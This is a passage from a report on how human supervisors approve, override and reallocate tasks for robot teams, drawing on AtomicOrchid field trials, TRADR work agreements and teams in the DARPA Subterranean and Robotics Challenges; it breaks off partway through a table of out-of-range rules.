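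The planner uses a multi-agent Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a team's joint actions lead from one situation to the next with certain probabilities. Solving it yields a policy, which lists what everyone should do in each situation. There are far too many possible situations to find an exact solution during a live emergency, so the planner computes an approximate one.

The planner's most useful feature for task reallocation is that it prepares for refusals. If a medic and a soldier share a task and the soldier refuses it, the medic also needs new work, and the change may affect everyone else. Replanning from scratch could take too long, so the planner makes two passes. In the first, it finds the best policy assuming everyone agrees. In the second, it uses that policy to prepare alternatives for the possible combinations of refusals. When the soldier refuses, the planner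 picks the matching alternative and doesn't offer the soldier that task again. A planner for robots could handle an operator's rejections the same way, quickly making a second proposal instead of leaving the robots idle.

In a 2015 laboratory study by ORCHID researchers, 40 participants oversaw several simulated drones on search tasks. In some scenarios, drones dropped out and someone had to redistribute their work. Participants assigned every drone by hand in some conditions, while in others an algorithm proposed an allocation that they could change. They had a lower workload and replanned better with the algorithm's help. This agrees with DEFACTO's finding that a person's orders alone are a poor way to keep a large team busy, although the laboratory participants had no other duties and no commander to answer to.

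### Sending plans out directly

To study how people respond to such a plan, the ORCHID researchers built AtomicOrchid, a game that volunteers play outdoors. An imaginary explosion has released a radioactive cloud over a university campus. Players on the ground are medics, soldiers, firefighters or transporters, and they have to carry targets to safe zones before the cloud arrives. Each type of target needs a particular pair of roles. Fuel, for example, needs a soldier and a transporter. Players who spend too long in the cloud "die". Only the headquarters players, whose job is roughly a supervisor's, can see the whole cloud. Players on the ground get only a radiation reading for where they are standing.

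The first version of the game had no planner. Headquarters sent text messages, which the players mostly did not acknowledge, and the players formed teams by talking to whoever was nearby. Fischer and colleagues then ran two further trials of two games each. In the first of these trials, the planner sent its instructions directly to the players while headquarters watched. In the second, a person at headquarters had to approve every plan before it went out.

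Sixteen people, most of them students, took part in the direct trial and received £15 each. The planner replanned whenever a pair completed a task or a player rejected one. It issued 51 assignments, of which players accepted 24 and rejected 11. In the other 16 cases, at least one player in the pair never replied.

Whether a pair complied depended largely on what they were doing when the instruction arrived. If they had just finished a task and the planner kept them together, they complied 21 times out of 23. If it told them to split up and find new partners, they complied half the time. If it interrupted a task they were already working on, they complied in 22% of cases. Ten of the 11 rejections involved an interruption. One team agreed to ignore all further instructions after the planner tried to interrupt it.

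One exchange shows how the trouble arose. Two players were on their way to target 44 when one of them was told to join somebody else and fetch target 46. "Do they know we are already on the task?" asked his partner. Six seconds after the first instruction, another arrived with a different partner and target. The first player set off to follow it, while the second proposed going to 46 anyway. After some argument, the second player, who no longer had a task, followed him. The planner had presumably calculated that these changes would reduce walking distance.

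Distance also kept players from following instructions. They carried out only one of the 17 instructions that paired a player with somebody far away. In one case, a player hesitated, then left her group to look for her new partner, but when she found him two minutes later, the planner had already given him another task.

Headquarters could intervene only through the shared text channel, over which it sent 147 messages in the two games. Sixteen were instructions about tasks or teams, and the players acted on five of them. When headquarters and the planner gave conflicting instructions, the players on the ground had to work out which to follow. The headquarters players said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the planner, not controlling it.

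Robots would not object to changing partners, but a new plan that turns a robot round halfway to its target still wastes travel, and an operator who has just understood what the robot was doing has to start again. The planner counted walking distance but ignored this disruption. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) had accounted for it in a model that chooses how much a robot should do by itself on each task. The model weighs the person's mental workload against the coordination needed to switch to a new division of work. It covered one person and one robot, for which that coordination is much simpler to estimate than for a dozen players.

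### Approving each plan

For the second trial, Fischer and colleagues gave headquarters a new screen with a map on one side and two columns on the other, one for proposed assignments and one for those in force. A headquarters player decided when to ask the planner for a plan, and could then approve it unchanged, drag people and targets into different combinations, or tick a box marked "keep" to protect an assignment while the planner reworked the others. Players on the ground could still press reject, but a rejection was now only a request, and headquarters made the final decision.

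| | Plans sent directly | Plans approved by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Rejected | 11 | 1 |
| At least one player didn't reply | 16 | 8 |
| Completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of all targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

Acceptance rose from 47% to 77%, and the share of assignments that players completed rose from about 40% to 72%. Fischer and colleagues found both differences statistically significant and concluded that the approval arrangement was preferable. But players rescued almost exactly the same share of the targets under both arrangements (last line of the table).

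The two results are compatible because a low completion rate does not necessarily mean fewer rescues. In the direct trial, the planner kept replacing its own assignments, and each one that players dropped counted as a failure even if somebody fetched the target later under another instruction. Players also completed several tasks that they had never formally accepted. The low rate therefore reflected frequent reassignment, and the arguments and detours that came with it. In the approval trial, headquarters removed or changed the proposals it disliked before they could fail. Counting all 50 assignments that the planner and headquarters produced, instead of the 39 that went out, lowers the completion rate from 72% to 56%. This is still higher than in the direct trial, but by a smaller margin.

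Other differences between the trials make it hard to attribute the improvement to approval. In the second trial, the players' phones showed each task on a map, while the earlier version used only text. The map seems to have reduced confusion about where to go and with whom. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that such changes, and differences between the groups, may have affected the comparison. They report the number of participants only for the direct trial. Their significance tests also treat every assignment as a separate observation, although a handful of people in two games produced all the assignments in each trial. A team that decides to ignore the planner will reject many assignments in a row, so the evidence is weaker than a probability of 0.003 suggests.

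The comparison is often useful to designers choosing between approval and a veto, but it didn't test a veto. In the direct trial, headquarters had no button to stop an assignment and no waiting period in which to do so. Only the players on the ground could refuse. Between the trials, the decision moved from the pair who would do the work, and who knew what they were already doing, to someone at a screen who could see everyone. For robots, this is more like moving a decision from the robot's own operator to the team's supervisor than like changing from a veto to approval.

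### What the approvers did with their power

Headquarters changed 11 of the planner's 45 proposals and approved the other 34 unchanged. Transcripts of the games show that headquarters sometimes reviewed proposals well, sometimes badly and sometimes hardly at all.

In the good case, a pair were already walking to target 03 but had not both pressed "accept", so the planner treated them as free and proposed sending them to 06. The headquarters player could see on the map where they were heading, information the planner did not use, and so ticked "keep" and asked for another plan. This prevented the kind of interruption that had caused so much trouble in the direct trial. The correction took 24 seconds, and the pair never knew about it.

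In the bad case, at the start of a game, the planner proposed four assignments. The headquarters player called them stupid and replaced three of the targets with the ones closest to the radioactive cloud. "I think we should get the far ones first," he told his colleague after confirming the change. Headquarters later had to cancel two of the assignments, two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud, and only one of the three new assignments succeeded. The planner had a forecast of the cloud's movement but no way to warn the player who was overruling it. RIAACT was meant to close that gap in the simulated fires.

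At other times headquarters seems to have approved plans without much thought. Fischer and colleagues noticed that it sometimes confirmed plans quickly and without discussion, letting through team changes that an edit would have prevented. They link this to complacency, in which people who have learned to trust an automatic system tend to miss its occasional errors. But quick approvals were not always careless. In another transcript, headquarters approved a plan two seconds after it appeared because its two players had agreed on the same target more than a minute earlier and were waiting for the planner to propose it.

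Approval took time even when everyone agreed. In the smooth case, the pair on the ground put down their target, then waited 12 seconds for headquarters to request a new plan and six more for it to confirm one. In a comparable case from the direct trial, the planner's next instruction arrived seven seconds after the drop-off. At the start of the game in which headquarters rewrote the plan, all the players stood idle for 38 seconds while it did so. These are single cases, and such delays are bearable in a half-hour game. But if one person supervised twenty robots that all finished tasks at different times, approval requests would queue up.

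Most of the recommendations from the trials also apply to robots. Fischer and colleagues propose that the planner should give feedback on a person's changes, perhaps by simulating the altered plan and showing the result. It could display the tasks it is likely to assign later, since headquarters was already planning ahead without help from the screen. It should also allow for getting no reply, because the connection is lost or the person is busy. After the direct trial, they also suggested showing players how a rejection would disrupt the other teams, whose tasks changed for reasons they could not see. They warn that measures against complacency usually mean more work for the person at headquarters, who may not have the attention to spare.

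### Agreements made before the mission

TRADR, the European project that took robots to the churches in Amatrice, tried to settle part of the approval question before operators became busy. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, start from the need to reassign tasks as circumstances change, while respecting how far people trust the robots and values such as safety, health and privacy. In a work agreement, the team decides in advance what a robot may do without asking, what it must announce and what it needs permission for.

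A hypothetical agreement for the two robots in the damaged office building could have three rules. Either robot may drive out without asking when its battery has only enough charge left for the trip plus three minutes. It must announce any change to the order in which it searches its assigned rooms. It needs permission to enter a space where a rescue crew may be working or to leave a room half searched. Under these rules, B could leave at once, and only A's move would need the operator's approval.

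Such an agreement spares the operator requests that have only one sensible answer. This should also help against complacency, because the remaining requests are more likely to need thought. The right people can also help make the agreement. An incident commander will not be looking at a robot operator's screen during the search, but could well spend ten minutes beforehand deciding which spaces the robots must stay out of.

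Someone or something then has to track whether the conditions hold. The system can't apply a rule about half-searched rooms unless it knows which robot is searching which room and how far it has got. TRADR's fourth-year report, *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, describes work on software intended to process the team's communication, track who had which task and what progress they had made, and use the working agreements to support the team. This is difficult when people assign tasks by voice, as they did in Amatrice. If the software misses a spoken instruction, it may apply the right rule with wrong information about who is doing what, much as AtomicOrchid's planner did with the pair who had forgotten to press "accept".

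Agreements also differ from the other arrangements when a robot loses contact. The robot stores the permissions the team gave before the mission, so it needs no radio link to use them. B can go home from the storeroom without contact, but A still can't enter the space behind the wall because it needs the operator's approval, which can't reach it. The team could add a clause that, for instance, lets A go and look if it has heard nothing from the operator for five minutes. But without a link, A can't find out whether a rescue crew has moved in behind the wall since the team wrote the clause.

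## How one supervisor redirected a robot team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, 2018–2021

In the Subterranean Challenge, one person supervised a team of real robots whose software could choose many of their tasks. DARPA started the challenge in September 2018 and held the final three years later. The earlier exercises in Los Angeles and Britain had tried a similar arrangement with simulated fire engines and student volunteers, but teams in the challenge also had to deal with radios that failed and robots that fell over. The evidence comes from the competition, the teams' own trials and simulations that one team ran after the final.

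### Objects, points and a single supervisor

DARPA wanted robots that could show rescuers what was inside a mine, an underground building or a cave before anyone went in. Teams with physical robots competed in a research coal mine near Pittsburgh in August 2019 (the tunnel circuit) and in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State in February 2020 (the urban circuit). DARPA cancelled the cave circuit planned for August 2020 because of the pandemic. The final, in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, combined all three kinds of terrain behind one entrance (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*).

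Teams scored by finding artifacts, which DARPA's *SubT Finals Artifacts Specification* describes as objects or features that could reasonably turn up underground. They included heated mannequins representing survivors, backpacks, mobile phones and pockets of carbon dioxide. A team earned a point by correctly reporting an artifact's type and giving its position to within five metres. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 artifacts and could send at most 45 reports. A team that forwarded everything its robots detected would soon have run out of reports, so it was worth having a person check the detections first.

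Once a robot had entered the course, only the supervisor could send it commands or receive its data. Four other team members could prepare the robots at the entrance. DARPA intended this restriction to limit human intervention and push teams towards autonomy. It also meant that the supervisor had to divide their time between redirecting robots and judging their finds.

### How a CSIRO robot worked out a bid

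Team CSIRO Data61 combined Australia's national science agency, the drone company Emesent, and Georgia Tech. In the final, it used two tracked robots, two four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics, and two drones. The ground robots divided tasks among themselves by bidding. The drones explored independently after the supervisor launched them and took no part in the bidding.

O'Brien, Williams and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Task Allocation Approaches for Coordinated Exploration of Subterranean Environments* where the tasks came from. As a robot mapped the course, it marked the frontiers, where ground it could drive on met unknown space. It grouped neighbouring frontiers into clusters up to about 15 metres across, and each cluster became an exploration task. The robot measured distances along drivable paths, so frontiers in adjoining rooms became separate tasks if the drive between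 them was long.

A robot could also create a task to return towards the base and exchange data, and another robot carrying that data could take over the trip. Only the supervisor created tasks to drop a radio relay or go to a particular place. The team had developed a way for robots to create relay tasks themselves, but didn't use it because a badly placed relay could block a narrow passage. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) report in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that Explorer, a rival team from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, had let its robots drop relays by themselves in the earlier circuits.

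Each task *j* has a base reward *c*ⱼ, which loses value the longer the robot takes to finish it. Suppose a robot plans to carry out its tasks in the order *p*, and *j* is the *k*-th of them. It expects to finish *j* after

*τ*ⱼ(*p*) = Σ (from *m* = 1 to *k*) of [*t*(*j*ₘ₋₁, *j*ₘ) + *T*(*j*ₘ)]

where *t* is the travel time between one task and the next, starting from the robot's current position, and *T* is the time spent on the task itself. The travel times allow for slopes, rough ground and risk. The whole plan is then worth

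*S*(*p*) = Σ (over the tasks *j* in *p*) of *λ*^(*τ*ⱼ(*p*)) × *c*ⱼ

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. In the final it was 0.774 per minute, so a reward lost almost a quarter of its value with every minute of delay.

To bid for a new task, the robot tries inserting it at each position *n* in its plan and takes the largest gain:

bid = max (over *n*) of *S*(*p* with *j* inserted at *n*) − *S*(*p*)

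The bid therefore includes the value lost by delaying the robot's other tasks. If a robot gives up a task, it recalculates the bids for the ones it keeps. The team limited how many tasks a robot could hold, because plans went out of date quickly. A robot with a full list could replace its last task with a better one only if the swap raised the value of its plan by more than a small margin, which prevented it from switching back and forth for trivial gains.

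### Spreading the robots out

A bid that depended only on time would often send several robots into the same area. O'Brien and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward for exploration tasks according to where the other robots were working. They calculated a penalty

*P*(*j*) = *uD*(*j*) + *vB*(*j*) + *wN*(*j*)

and multiplied the base reward by *λ*^*P*(*j*). The three parts are

*D*(*j*) = Σ (over *e* in *E*(*j*)) of *t*(*e*)

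*B*(*j*) = Σ (over *j*′ in *X*) Σ (over *e* in both *E*(*j*) and *E*(*j*′)) of *t*(*e*)

*N*(*j*) = Σ (over *j*′ in *X*) of max{0, *r* − *t*(*j*, *j*′)}

Here *E*(*j*) is the set of passages on the route from the base to task *j*, and *X* is the set of exploration tasks that other robots hold. *D* measures how deep the task lies. *B* measures how much its route overlaps with the routes to other robots' tasks, and *N* grows when another robot's task is closer than the threshold *r* of 30 metres. In the final the weights were *u* = −0.3, *v* = 0.25 and *w* = 1.2. The negative weight rewards depth. Each robot therefore tends to continue down its current passage, while the team spreads across different passages.

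The simulations measured how much this coordination helped without a supervisor. Four simulated robots had 30 minutes to explore a tunnel, urban or cave world, with 16 trials of each combination. They covered 66.3% of the tunnel world with bidding and the adjusted rewards, 61.4% when they only shared maps, and 56.6% when they shared nothing. When they had to return with data after 15 minutes out of contact, the tunnel figures were 45.9%, 37.0% and 32.2%. In the urban and cave worlds, adding bidding to map sharing changed coverage by less than three percentage points. These worlds were smaller and split into three branches near the start, so there was less to coordinate once the robots had gone down different branches. The simulations never used bidding and the adjusted rewards separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

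### Settling who gets the task

The CSIRO team had no auctioneer. Each robot broadcast its bids and kept its own list of tasks, and all the robots updated their lists by the same rules. A robot accepted another's version of a task if one of these conditions held, in order of priority:

1. The message showed that the task was finished.
2. The message contained a more recent manual assignment by the supervisor.
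3. Both versions showed an owner, and the message had the higher bid. The robots settled ties by the alphabetical order of their names.
4. The message contained a more recent change to the task's status or bid.

The last rule covers cases that the robots can't settle from the bids. Suppose robot A believes that B, now out of radio range, is doing a task, and C arrives and reports that nobody has it. B may have given it up, or C may never have heard that B took it. Under the rule, A and C both accept the more recent information, so they agree, though they may be wrong. Robots within range of each other could go on settling tasks this way without contact with the supervisor.

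Robots also released tasks they couldn't complete, usually because they had stopped making progress. The software then blocked the task for 30 × 2^*f*, where *f* is the number of failures. If the unit is seconds, as seems likely, the block lasted one minute after the first failure and four minutes after the third. The task stayed on the list in case another robot, or the same one from another direction, could reach it later.

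### How the supervisor changed the outcome

Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe the supervisor's screen in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*. The screen showed a three-dimensional map with the robots, a pin for each task and lines joining each robot to its tasks. The supervisor could override the robots by right-clicking a pin to cancel a task, assign it to a robot or take it away, even if another robot was already carrying it out.

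The supervisor could also change what the robots would choose next. Every bid had a priority level and a value, and a higher-priority task beat any lower-priority one, whatever their rewards. Tasks the supervisor created had a higher priority by default. To influence many tasks at once, the supervisor drew a priority region on the map. A geometric region affected the tasks inside its boundary, while a graph-based region also affected everything beyond it, as seen from the base. Graph-based regions suited exploration because the supervisor could prioritize a passage without knowing where it led. A region could attract robots or keep them away, and it could be limited to one robot or one type of task.

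The supervisor did not have to approve reallocations. The robots made the change, and the supervisor saw it on the map when the radio was working. In the corridor example, this corresponds to "report later", with the addition that the supervisor could override the change. The supervisor could also use priorities to influence decisions the robots had not yet made. These priorities resembled the work agreements in TRADR, except that the supervisor could change them during the mission and they ranked tasks without forbidding any.

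In the final, the supervisor suspected that a large unexplored area lay to the right of Bear, one of the tracked robots. He marked the passages on the left as low priority and those on the right as high priority. This let him redirect Bear without having to choose a destination inside a space that nobody had seen. Bear took an exploration task on the right and later found a large cave.

Chen and colleagues also measured how the four ground robots spent their time in the final.

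| Robot | Ordinary tasks, chosen by bidding | Tasks the supervisor created or prioritized | Direct commands or teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.8% | 4.1% | 30.0% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12.5% | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Bluey (Spot) | 14.1% | 72.8% | 13.1% |
| Bingo (Spot) | 10.5% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The high figures for the two Spots count all the time each robot spent on prioritized tasks, so one region drawn in a few seconds could account for many minutes. They show how far the supervisor's wishes shaped each robot's work, but they are a poor measure of how much attention the supervisor gave it.

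Chen (2024) notes in *Distributed Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication-Limited Environments* that every robot except Bear worked mainly on tasks from the allocation system until it failed. About 20 minutes into the run, Bingo fell and couldn't get up, and the supervisor lost contact with it. He later lost contact with Bluey too, so he used waypoints, which are points on the map for a robot to drive to, to turn Bear into a moving relay that might reach both of them. He had also steered Bluey by waypoints at the start, to keep it out of a railway tunnel where it had tripped in a practice run. The allocation system's bids took account of slopes and rough ground, but apparently not of Bluey's earlier fall.

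The supervisor said afterwards that he didn't feel limited when directing the robots at a high level. However, his priority regions sometimes didn't cover the whole area he meant, and robots then chose tasks he had not intended. The screen didn't show why a robot had picked a task, so he had to guess. Chen and colleagues proposed showing whether a priority region, a manual assignment or a conflict with another robot had affected the choice.

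### One priority, two changes

An invented example shows how setting a priority for one task can move a different task. Robots A and B are back in the damaged office building, and the supervisor has asked them to visit a corridor, a storeroom and a stairwell. These are "go to" tasks, because a CSIRO robot could hold only one exploration task at a time, so the exploration penalty doesn't apply. Each task is worth 100 points and takes one minute once the robot arrives. The discount is 0.774 per minute, as in the final.

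| Travel time in minutes | Corridor | Storeroom | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| From B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| From the corridor | – | 2 | 5 |
| From the storeroom | 2 | – | 3 |

With equal priorities, A starts with the corridor, which it can finish in two minutes, so it bids 100 × 0.774² ≈ 60. B starts with the storeroom and bids 46. B could then finish the stairwell after 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes in total, so it bids 17. A would need eight minutes and bids only 13, so B gets the stairwell as well.

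The supervisor gives the stairwell a higher priority. Both robots have to consider it first, and B wins it with a bid of 28 against A's 22. B would now reach the storeroom later, so its bid for that task falls from 46 to 10. A can go there after the corridor, and takes over the task with a bid of 28.

| Task | Bids by A and B, equal priorities | Who does it, and when it is finished | Bids by A and B, stairwell first | Who does it, and when it is finished |
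|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 60 and 28 | A, 2 minutes | 60 and 6 | A, 2 minutes |
| Storeroom | 28 and 46 | B, 3 minutes | 28 and 10 | A, 5 minutes |
| Stairwell | 13 and 17 | B, 7 minutes | 22 and 28 | B, 5 minutes |

With one choice, the supervisor gets the stairwell searched two minutes sooner, without working out which robot should go. But that choice also reassigns the storeroom to a different robot and delays the search there by two minutes. Under an approval scheme, the supervisor would have seen the reassignment before it happened, but here it happens automatically. The supervisor would usually want this, but if he had sent B towards the storeroom because only B carried a thermal camera, the reassignment would be a mistake unless the software took the camera into account.

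### Why CSIRO moved away from waypoints

Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, trace how the team changed its method from one event to the next. At a trial event in a Colorado mine in April 2019, before the team adopted bidding, the robots could only follow waypoints. Commanding them by hand, starting them up and dealing with radio problems overloaded the operator.

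At the tunnel circuit that August, each robot could explore by itself, but the operators mostly preferred to set waypoints because they had practised that more. Waypoints worked only with a good connection. The operator spent much of the time fixing communication problems, which the robots made worse by driving over the relays and damaging them. The team then stopped developing its own radio system, bought one, and concentrated on robots that could work beyond radio range.

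In the urban circuit, the operator typically gave a robot a starting point and left it to explore and return with its data. The ground robots covered 7.9 kilometres over four runs. One tracked robot drove more than 1.3 kilometres and observed seven objects, mostly in this mode. When robots came back to deliver data, they often didn't return to where they had been exploring, and several clustered near the entrance. The team used task allocation to address the clustering. The robots also drove past small doorways that led to six objects the team might otherwise have found. According to Chen and colleagues, the urban circuit convinced the team that the operator should be able to point out promising areas and step in when something unexpected happened.

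The team first relied on bidding in a trial in Australian caves, which it arranged after DARPA cancelled the cave circuit. It used bidding for most of the missions, and the operator helped when robots got stuck or changed the priorities of tasks. Several robots rolled over, which the team attributed to slipping, ground giving way and operators driving without understanding the terrain well enough. The team had the strong impression that the robots drove more reliably on their own. The caves were small enough to keep good radio links throughout, so the trial did not test how guidance would work when the supervisor lost contact.

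Hudson and colleagues concluded that the robots that scored most at each event used the highest level of autonomy available. Autonomy may have raised their scores, but operators may also have been more willing to leave a robot alone when it was already working well. The team also changed its robots, radios and maps between events, so the improvement can't all be due to the move away from waypoints.

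### The trouble with rewards

Bidding removed the work of choosing waypoints, but it required a reward value for each task. Hudson and colleagues found it hard to set rewards that produced sensible behaviour, and introduced priority levels partly to avoid this problem. With priority levels, a supervisor can put a task first without calculating whether its reward should be 150 points or 400.

In the cave trial, all exploration tasks had the same reward, and the software gave each one of three priorities according to the size of the frontier. The robots followed the main passage and filled in the details later. But O'Brien and colleagues found that rewarding size was counterproductive. A narrow tunnel ranked below a large room nearby, so a robot might abandon the tunnel halfway. Small doorways also ranked low, although they often led to new rooms. For the final, the team ignored size and used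 a penalty based on depth, overlap and distance between robots. The penalty used the same units as travel, so the developers could think of each weight as making a drive longer or shorter.

Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on Explorer, noted in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* that CSIRO had to tune its rewards for different environments and still needed manual tasks for the operator to give guidance. They saw this as a reason to let the operator adjust how much autonomy a robot had, so that its choices would not conflict with the operator's intentions. CSIRO's supervisor could influence the bidding, while Explorer's operator could take a robot out of autonomous exploration.

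### Explorer's adjustable autonomy

Explorer called its method "sliding mode autonomy". The operator could leave a robot to explore, send it to a waypoint or drive it manually, switching between these modes as the situation required. Software on the robot used a behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions) to determine which behaviour was in control.

Sriganesh and colleagues developed the idea further after the competition. Their later system has four modes, which they describe as similar to Explorer's:

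| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | Drives the robot directly | Follows the commands |
| Smart joystick | Indicates a direction | Avoids obstacles and finds a way through narrow spaces |
| Waypoint | Picks a destination | Finds its way there |
| Exploration | Selects the mode | Chooses where to go within an area |

The robot chooses its own destinations only in exploration mode. In the later system, the robot can reject a change. For example, it rejects a request for smart joystick mode if its mapping software isn't running, because it needs that software to avoid obstacles. The operator's screen shows only the currently valid commands.

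A sliding system makes it clear who is in charge of a robot at any time. With CSIRO's priorities, a robot might follow the supervisor's wishes for one task and its own calculations for the next. But the operator of a sliding system has to set the level for each robot and remember to set it back. In the Subterranean Challenge, Explorer stationed helpers beside the operator to give reminders about tasks, so that the operator could concentrate on the robots. The helpers did not give the robots commands themselves.

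### Overrides and object approval at CERBERUS

CERBERUS, an international team led from Switzerland, Norway and the United States, used four-legged ANYmal robots, drones and a wheeled rover. The supervisor assigned each robot an area instead of having the robots bid for tasks, and each robot explored its area independently, choosing its own route. In *CERBERUS*, Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022) describe a control screen from which the supervisor could override a robot's current behaviour. The supervisor could change the boundaries of the robot's area or replace the waypoint its planner had chosen.

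Overrides helped when the software lacked information. In a practice run before the final, an ANYmal exploring the urban section came to a long staircase leading down. Its laser scanner couldn't detect the bottom, so the planner found no route. The supervisor realized what had happened and sent the robot down with a waypoint. In the tunnel circuit, after both ANYmals could no longer continue, the supervisor drove the rover by joystick and scored four of the team's five points.

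During the tunnel circuit, the supervisor set a drone's boundaries incorrectly, and it stopped exploring when it could have gone on. At that event he had to use a separate computer for each ground robot, another for the drones and one more for reporting objects. The team had reduced these to one by the final. Tranzatto and colleagues wrote that his role had shifted from telling each robot where to go and how to get there towards coordinating a group.

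In the final, the supervisor sent one ANYmal into the cave section, one into the tunnels and one into the urban area, then sent a fourth into the cave. He gave them new tasks when they came back into radio contact. While exploring, a robot could return home or move to a different frontier without his approval. The robots had no information about each other's discoveries, so two of them could report the same object.

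The supervisor did have to approve the objects that robots reported. For each one, the computer made a sound and displayed the picture with a box around the supposed object. The supervisor could accept it, reject it or correct its type. Accepted objects appeared on the map, where he decided whether to use one of the 45 reports on each. CSIRO's operator reviewed detections in much the same way. During one run of the urban circuit, a CSIRO detector overwhelmed the operator with 13.3 reports a minute, so the team raised the threshold to reduce the rate to between five and seven.

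CERBERUS had the same difficulty in the final. It had set its carbon dioxide detector to respond at half the concentration DARPA specified, so that robots would detect a leak from further away and the supervisor could decide where to send them. One ANYmal sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. These added to a queue the supervisor had to work through while controlling the robots, and he scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. He spent all of the last seven minutes deciding which objects to report, and gave the robots no new exploration goals.

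This is some of the best evidence from the contest about approval, although it concerns objects, not tasks. The robots could keep exploring while their reports waited. If they had needed approval before each change of task, a queue that long would have stopped them. However, a badly chosen threshold caused the backlog, and a system that asked for approval less often might have avoided it. The supervisor was also directing robots during those 18 minutes, so the gas reports may not explain the whole gap in scoring.

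### The final placings

| Place | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CERBERUS | 23 |
| 2 | CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| 3 | MARBLE | 18 |
| 4 | Explorer | 17 |
| 5 | CoSTAR | 13 |
| 6 | CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| 7 (tied) | Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| 7 (tied) | Robotika | 2 |

CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it had scored its last point earlier than CSIRO, by 45 seconds according to O'Brien and colleagues. CERBERUS received $2 million and CSIRO received $1 million. Kottege and colleagues wrote that CSIRO was one minute, one centimetre or one more reported object away from first place.

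The scores in the table can't be used to rank ways of supervising robots, because the two leading teams tied with very different arrangements. The supervisor assigned areas on one team, and the robots bid for tasks on the other. Results also changed from event to event. Explorer had won the tunnel circuit and CoSTAR the urban one. CERBERUS had come sixth and then fifth, although its supervisor could already override the robots and approve objects at both events.

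The placings can't isolate the effect of approval, because the teams differed in almost everything else too, including their robots, radios, maps, object detectors and supervisors. Each team had only one scored run in the final, and breakdowns had a large effect. CSIRO lost one robot, Bingo, after 20 minutes and another, Rat, after 40. The four ANYmals that CERBERUS sent in were operational for 31% to 69% of their time on the course.

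The score also measured only part of what a supervisor was trying to achieve. *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) describes the final, in which Explorer covered the most sectors but came fourth. Teams got points only for objects that their robots recognized, located accurately and reported in time.

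## What competition robots did out of radio contact, 2013–2021

A supervisor in the Subterranean Challenge could redirect only the robots within radio range, so each team had to decide beforehand what any robots out of range would do. Rescue-robot competitions already included a smaller version of this problem. The RoboCup Rescue league, an annual contest in mock disaster sites, designated parts of its course as radio drop-out zones. An operator could drive a robot to the edge of a zone, but inside it the robot had to navigate by itself until it regained contact.

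Two DARPA contests made poor radio links the normal condition. In the Robotics Challenge, the link carried very little data but stayed open, so operators could keep approving what the robot did next. In the Subterranean Challenge, the link often dropped completely, and the robots relied on onboard rules. All of this evidence comes from competitions, where losing a robot lowered a team's score and there were no real victims to rescue.

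### Approving the next move over a thin link

The DARPA Robotics Challenge held its trials in December 2013 and its finals in June 2015. Robots, many of them humanoid, opened doors, turned valves and climbed stairs while their operators worked out of sight. The contest is evidence about operator approval over a failing communications link, but not about moving tasks between robots, because each team ran only one.

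At the trials, DARPA switched the link every minute between one megabit per second with a round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds and 100 kilobits per second with a round-trip delay of one second. At the finals, a link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open for commands and basic readings. A much faster one-way link carried back pictures and laser scans, but while the robot was indoors, DARPA opened it for only a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

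At 9,600 bits per second, an approval arrives almost immediately, while a 100-kilobyte photograph takes about 83 seconds. The operator could therefore nearly always approve a move, but often had to judge it from a view up to half a minute old. The delay matters less for a robot standing in front of a valve than for one walking through a passage where things move.

Many teams dealt with gaps in radio contact by having the operator approve a whole movement at once. The operator marked an object, such as a valve, in the latest scan, and the software planned how to reach it. The operator then watched an on-screen model of the robot carry out the plan, and either approved it or asked for a different one. One approval could cover a complete reach or several steps, which the robot could finish during a blackout. A preview does not catch every error, though. If the operator has marked the valve in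 the wrong place, the preview still shows the robot turning it successfully.

Holly Yanco, Adam Norton and colleagues watched eight teams at the trials, both in the control rooms and beside the robots. Teams did better if they combined several sensors in one view, used fewer operators and automated more. Norton and colleagues later studied 20 of the 23 teams at the finals. The teams that performed well tended to divide work sensibly between operator and robot, and to combine sensor data in views that the operator could look at from different angles. These findings are correlations, and the teams also differed in hardware, funding and practice, so they are more useful as design advice than as proof of how operator approval affects performance.

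Christopher Atkeson and colleagues gathered reports from several of the teams, in which operator errors made up a significant share of the mistakes. They argued that research on how people and robots interact would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. Tranzatto and colleagues report the same of CERBERUS's first two Subterranean events, and blame the pressure of competition, the number of computers the supervisor had to use, and too little practice in unfamiliar places.

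### Rules for leaving radio range

Most of the subterranean course was out of range of any radio at the entrance, so the robots could not wait for an operator's answer at every step. The table shows the main rules that robots from four of the teams followed to change tasks without operator approval.

| Team | What sets off the change | What the robot does | When the supervisor learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
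| CERBERUS, no time budget | Several failed attempts in a row to reach the base computer | Retraces its path until the link returns | When the link returns, usually soon |
| CERBERUS, with a time budget | The budget runs out | Heads home | When it comes back into range, up to twice the budget after it left |
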